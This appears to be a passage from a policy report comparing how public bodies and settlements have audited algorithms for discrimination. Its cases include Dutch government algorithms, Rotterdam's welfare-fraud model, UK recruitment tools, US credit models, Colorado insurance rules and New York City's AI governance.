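### Why the settlement changed more than the audits

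| | Meta's settlement | Digital Services Act audits |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Numerical limits on variance by race and sex | Broad duties, some of which the platform defines |
| Access | Figures that Meta supplied | A right to all relevant data |
| Payer | Meta, which proposed the reviewer | The platform, which chooses the auditor |
| Sanction | Court enforcement until June 2026 | Fines of up to 6% of turnover, after a separate investigation |

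The settlement reduced a measured disparity, and there is no evidence that the European audits have done so. The platform paid for the auditing in both cases, the European auditors were entitled to far more data than Guidehouse received, and the possible fines are larger in Europe, so none of these can explain the difference.

The target is the most plausible explanation. Guidehouse only had to calculate a number and compare it with a limit, and a court could act if Meta missed the target. Another possible cause is that the US government had identified a specific harm before it negotiated the remedy, whereas the European auditors had to examine dozens of duties at once. Two schemes are too few to separate these causes. A comparison within Meta provides better evidence. The company used the same system for housing, job and credit advertisements but had binding targets only for housing, and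 tests by Imana and colleagues found a clear improvement only in housing advertisements.

More specific rules seem to influence European platforms too. In July 2025 the Commission published detailed guidelines on protecting minors, and Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now measure their own procedures against them. The Commission could address discrimination in the same way by limiting disparities in who sees job and housing advertisements. If the limit were based on people instead of impressions, and total reach were not allowed to fall, a platform could not meet it by showing the advertisement to fewer people. European auditors could then use their right to data to check the platform's figures, which Guidehouse was unable to do.

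## What public bodies have found when they inspected algorithms themselves

Under the Digital Services Act, platforms choose and pay their own auditors. Public officials don't have to please a client. Several public bodies have already examined algorithms themselves, and most of them used older powers to audit public spending, protect personal data or supervise banks.

### Nine Dutch government algorithms

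The Netherlands Court of Audit checks how the national government spends money and carries out policy. It has a legal right to government records but can only recommend changes. When it began studying algorithms in 2021, the government had no common list of requirements for them, so the court wrote one covering management, the model and its data, privacy, IT security and ethics.

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit checked nine algorithms, each used by a different organisation, against a list of basic requirements. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) says the court chose algorithms in current use that had a large effect on people and a high risk of misuse. Three met all the requirements. One matched traffic fines to number plates, another helped decide who was medically fit to drive, and the third checked benefit payments.

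The other six failed, some on basic points. The office that oversees identity documents had bought software to judge passport photographs but could not verify that it judged them correctly, so the office would not have known if the software rejected darker-skinned people's photographs more often. The police predicted where and when crime was likely without checking the predictions for bias. Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

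These findings show that bodies failed to check for discrimination, but they don't establish that discrimination occurred. A minister made this point in an answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The court had found too few checks for bias in the police system, but without examining the algorithm more deeply, it could not say whether the system selected places on discriminatory grounds.

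The minister responsible for digital government promised to work with the organisations on the faults. The police and the migration service were less receptive, and the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) called their response "particularly worrying". The police objected that the court had judged them by general privacy law, although a separate law governs police data. The minister in charge of the police nevertheless asked them to keep better records of their checks for bias, and the police set up a working group on the recommendations.

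The court also warned against simply switching algorithms off. The Social Insurance Bank had stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets. Its staff then had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

The audits have continued on a small scale. The court (Algemene Rekenkamer) examines three algorithms a year, according to the interior ministry's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). In 2026 it examined another police algorithm, iTrechter.

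A wider survey in 2024 found 433 AI systems in use or on trial in the national government, 120 of them in regular use. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that about half lacked a proper risk assessment and only 5% appeared in the public register. Government bodies rated 30 systems as high-risk, but the Algemene Rekenkamer pointed out that they had an incentive to choose a lower rating because high-risk systems face strict requirements under the EU's AI Act.

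### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017, the city of Rotterdam used a model to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The city's audit office, an independent body that reports to the council, examined the model in 2021. Like the national court, it has a right to the government's documents but cannot order changes.

Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *Gekleurde technologie* ("Coloured Technology") warned that the model could produce biased results, for example because one of its inputs, poor literacy, could act as a proxy for ethnicity. It found that the city had not done enough to prevent this. Recipients also could not find out what part the model had played when they were invited to a new investigation. The city's executive accepted all six of the report's recommendations.

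The audit office described a risk but did not measure it. Journalists measured it later, after nearly two years of requests and negotiation. Rotterdam gave the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports the model and its code, and accidentally included the training data in another file. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, explains that the model used 315 inputs, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Each year the city investigated about 1,000 of the people with the highest scores.

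The journalists made two copies of the training data, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and ran both through the model. They counted how many people in each copy scored above the level that marked the riskiest 10% of the original data. About 9.0% of the "men" and 11.3% of the "women" did, so being a woman made a person 1.25 times as likely to be flagged. In the same kind of test, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch.

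The four-fifths rule would miss a gap like this. If the favourable outcome is not being flagged, the selection rates are 88.7% for women and 91.0% for men, and the impact ratio is 0.97. When a system flags a small share of people for something unpleasant, an inspector should compare the groups' flag rates.

In their test, the journalists could not compare error rates because they did not know which people in the data had committed fraud. The data also contained very few young people and a far higher rate of fraud than the city's welfare population as a whole. But Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and confirmed that it had reached similar conclusions from its own tests.

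The model was also not very good at finding fraud. According to the city's own documents, it was only 50% better than choosing people at random. Random checks had found some kind of violation in about 21% of recipients, so the model would presumably have found one in about 32%. On that estimate, about 680 of every 1,000 people investigated had done nothing wrong.

Sources differ on when and why Rotterdam stopped using the model. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* says it stopped in 2023, after the journalists published. The city told Braun and colleagues that it had withdrawn the model in 2021, after internal tests found bias it could not remove. The audit office's report came out that same year and may well have contributed, although other scandals were also putting pressure on Dutch welfare agencies.

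Three years later the audit office looked again at the council's request. The city had set up a system for approving algorithms and a public register listing 20 of them. The auditors found more than 60 that might be risky, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*. They called internal supervision weak and objected that civil servants, rather than elected politicians, were deciding which ethical risks to accept. The city cited the audit office's work when it revised its rules in October 2025; Gemeente Rotterdam (2025) sets out the changes. Rules alone may not be enough, since Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Publiekssamenvatting rekenkamerrapport 'Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes'* (2025) concluded that staff in Utrecht did not always follow that city's rules for algorithms.

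### British audits of recruitment tools

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, can compel a company to submit to an audit, but it relied on consent for its study of recruitment software. Between August 2023 and May 2024, its staff visited suppliers of tools that find, screen or score candidates. They read policies and design documents and interviewed technical staff, but their stated method did not include running the tools on applications.

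The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) describes serious faults that its auditors found. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, which could allow disparate treatment. One supplier had not formally tested its tool's accuracy before launch and relied on its being "at least better than random". Some suppliers guessed candidates' sex and ethnicity, often from their names, and used the guesses to test for bias.

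Many suppliers used the four-fifths rule as their minimum standard, and wrong guesses can make a tool appear to meet it. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.7. The supplier's software guesses the sex of one person in five wrongly, regardless of whether the tool advanced them:

- The "men" are 80 men and 20 women, of whom the tool advanced 40 + 7 = 47.
- The "women" are 20 men and 80 women, of whom the tool advanced 10 + 28 = 38.

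The measured ratio is 0.38 / 0.47 = 0.81, so the tool passes. The ICO told suppliers to collect the information directly from candidates, although the New York audits show that many decline to give it.

The ICO made 296 recommendations. The companies accepted 97% of them in full and the rest in part, but it is less clear how many they carried out. In its press statement, the ICO (2024) said it had confirmed that the companies had implemented its recommended actions. According to its full report, however, the ICO had gone back only to certain companies with significant outstanding risks, and confirmed that they had done work "towards implementing" the recommendations.

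The ICO then gathered evidence from more than 30 employers and published its findings on 31 March 2026 (Technology's Legal Edge, *UK ICO report on automated decision-making in recruitment*, 2026). Many employers thought their software only supported human decisions, but the ICO concluded that the software was probably making some decisions alone, which triggers extra legal safeguards. Rejections were the main problem. An employer with 10,000 applications for 100 jobs saves little time if someone has to review every rejection properly.

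A few employers regularly checked their results for bias, but many had not fully considered whether their hiring was discriminatory. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* describes the regulator's work as voluntary engagement, "not an audit or investigation", and its *Key findings* states that the work did not cover outcomes, so the ICO did not check the results for bias itself. Because the employers volunteered, those with the most to hide may not have taken part. The ICO has indicated that it may take enforcement action against employers that ignore its guidance.

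### Credit models and US bank examiners

US bank examiners have stronger powers than any of these bodies, because they can demand a bank's models and records without a complaint or the bank's consent. For decades, they have checked banks for discrimination in lending, which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids.

The most advanced reviews of algorithms came from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In January 2025 the bureau described examinations of credit card lenders whose scoring models sometimes had more than 1,000 inputs. Black and Hispanic applicants did worse than white applicants under these models. The examiners used freely available software to search for other versions of the models, and found some that appeared to narrow the gaps while predicting repayment about as well.

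Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.7, and 5.0% of borrowers default. If the examiners find a version that approves 60% and 51%, the ratio rises to 0.85, while the default rate rises only to 5.1%. The search for a less harmful alternative is the last step of a disparate impact case, and an applicant without access to the model could hardly carry it out. The bureau told the lenders to test their models for such gaps and set up a process for considering alternatives.

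Examiners usually have to estimate race from surnames and addresses, because lenders generally may not ask for it except on mortgage applications. Wrong guesses are therefore a problem for them, as they were for the British suppliers. The bureau did not name the lenders or report how many more people got credit as a result.

Federal agencies have largely stopped doing reviews of this kind. The bureau published these findings only weeks before its acting director halted most of its work. In August 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation followed the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency in telling its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact, and in November the bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its lending rules. Examiners can still look for disparate treatment, but a model that leaves out race will often pass that test, however much its results differ by race.

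In July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. She alleged that one of its models had used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that the company had not tested its models for such effects. The settlement requires Earnest to test its models and report to her office.

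### Colorado's rules for insurers

Colorado adopted a separate law on insurance in 2021, three years before its ill-fated AI Act. It applies when insurers use outside data about consumers, such as credit or purchasing records, or algorithms that draw on such data. Under the law, an insurer discriminates unfairly if three things are true:

- The data or algorithm correlates with a protected trait, such as race or sex.
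- Its use leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for the group.
- That outcome exceeds the reasonable correlation with the insurer's expected losses and costs.

The third condition is a compromise between discrimination law and ordinary insurance pricing. If a group costs an insurer 10% more in claims, the insurer can probably charge its members about 10% more on average but would struggle to defend charging them 25% more.

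The state's insurance division has left most of the examining to insurers. Since late 2023, life insurers have had to list the outside data and models they use, document how they test them for unfair discrimination, and report to the division every year. In October 2025 the division extended these duties to car and health insurers. The rules go further than the British audits because reporting is compulsory and the division can penalise insurers that don't comply. But an insurer that designs its own test can choose one it expects to pass.

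In September 2023 the division drafted a standard test for life insurance. Insurers would have estimated applicants' race from their names and addresses, and compared approval rates after allowing for factors such as the type and size of the policy. A statistically significant gap of five percentage points or more would have required them to find out which inputs caused it. If an insurer approved 85% of white applicants and 79% of comparable Black applicants, the six-point gap, if statistically significant, would have triggered this search, even though the impact ratio of 0.93 easily meets the four-fifths rule.

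The division had not adopted the draft when it extended the other rules in 2025. No public results show whether any insurer has changed its prices or approved more people because of the law.

### New York City's own AI tools

The New York State Comptroller, whose office found the city's enforcement of its hiring law ineffective, has also examined how the city governs its agencies' use of AI. State law lets the office audit the city, but the city does not have to follow its recommendations. The first audit, published in 2023, covered four agencies, including the police and the children's services department. The buildings department told the auditors it needed no AI policy because it used no AI. But it let facade inspectors use AI to find defects and did not require them to report it, according to Forum.

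In a follow-up published on 27 August 2026, the office found that the city had "partially implemented" all three of the office's earlier recommendations, Smart Cities Dive reports. The city had defined AI, set up a steering committee and issued preliminary guidance on generative AI. But it still lacked procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias, requirements for approving new tools and a complete list of the tools in use. City & State adds that agencies reported their own tools, risk assessments were often voluntary and the public had no formal way to raise concerns.

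The city council has ordered the creation of an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess the tools and handle complaints. The office was due by June 2026. By late summer the city had budgeted for six posts but had announced nothing further about the office's work.

The state auditors examined policies, not the tools themselves. The New York City Comptroller examined what one tool produced, and the resulting *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concluded that the city's AI chatbot appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information, a problem that reading the rules for approving chatbots would not have revealed.

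### What the inspectors could and could not establish

| Inspector | Could it order changes? | What it examined | Did it compare results for different groups? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands Court of Audit | No | Records and controls for nine algorithms | No | The minister asked the police to record bias checks, and yearly audits continue |
| Rotterdam audit office | No | The design and management of a fraud model | No, but journalists later did | The city withdrew the model |
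| ICO (recruitment suppliers) | Not in these voluntary audits | Documents and interviews | No, it reviewed suppliers' tests | Suppliers accepted nearly all recommendations in full |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Yes | Credit models and lending results | Yes, with estimated race | Lenders had to consider fairer models, but the bureau then halted most of its work |
| Colorado insurance division | Yes | Insurers' own reports | It left this to insurers | The rules now cover car and health insurers |
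| New York State Comptroller | No | City policies and records | No | The city partly implemented three recommendations |

The inspectors repeatedly found problems that the organisations using the algorithms had missed, mostly because those organisations had not looked. Rotterdam's code included a test of whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city told the journalists that nobody had used it. Requiring organisations to run such checks and show an inspector the results could therefore achieve a good deal. The bank examiners did the harder work of building alternatives that the lenders had not considered.

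Legal force only partly explains what changed. Rotterdam gave up its model without an order, while New York City had only partly carried out its recommendations after three years. Rotterdam acted during a national scandal in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The Dutch data protection authority, which had binding powers, fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for unlawful and discriminatory use of data on parents' nationality. A recommendation may be enough when politicians are already under pressure, but it is less dependable when there is little public attention, which is when routine inspections are supposed to help.

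Few of these bodies have published how many technical specialists they employ on algorithms, but judging by their output, they probably employ few. The Netherlands Court of Audit, at three a year, would need 40 years to examine the 120 AI systems that the national government regularly used in 2024. New York City's six posts would have to cover every agency. This shortage may also explain why most inspectors read documents instead of testing software, since an ordinary auditor can check whether a risk assessment exists. The Dutch list of requirements at least lets auditors without much technical training find the weakest organisations, and specialists could then test those organisations' algorithms.

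None of the six bodies has published figures comparing how people fared before and after its work. Rotterdam, for example, could have reported whether investigations of women and people with poor Dutch fell after 2021, and how much fraud it then missed. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an academic audit of a public employment agency, shows that such measurement is possible. It uses five years of real decisions to compare groups at each stage of recruitment and over time. It also notes that few independent evaluations exist of systems that public bodies have put into use.

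Published cases probably make algorithms in general look worse than they are. The Netherlands Court of Audit chose risky algorithms to inspect, so its six failures out of nine do not mean that two-thirds of government algorithms would fail. In a 2024 interview cited by *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority said it found discriminatory government algorithms almost everywhere it looked, but regulators look at algorithms that seem suspicious. Inspectors also have less reason to publicise a review that found nothing, and bank examiners normally keep all their findings confidential.

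One well-known inspection cleared an algorithm. In 2019 a software developer complained online that the Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, and other couples told similar stories. New York's financial regulator demanded records from Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, and analysed nearly 400,000 applications. In 2021 it reported that men and women with similar credit histories had received similar results, and that it had found no unlawful discrimination. The regulator had good reason to publish because the complaint had spread widely. The public might never have heard about a routine review that reached the same conclusion.
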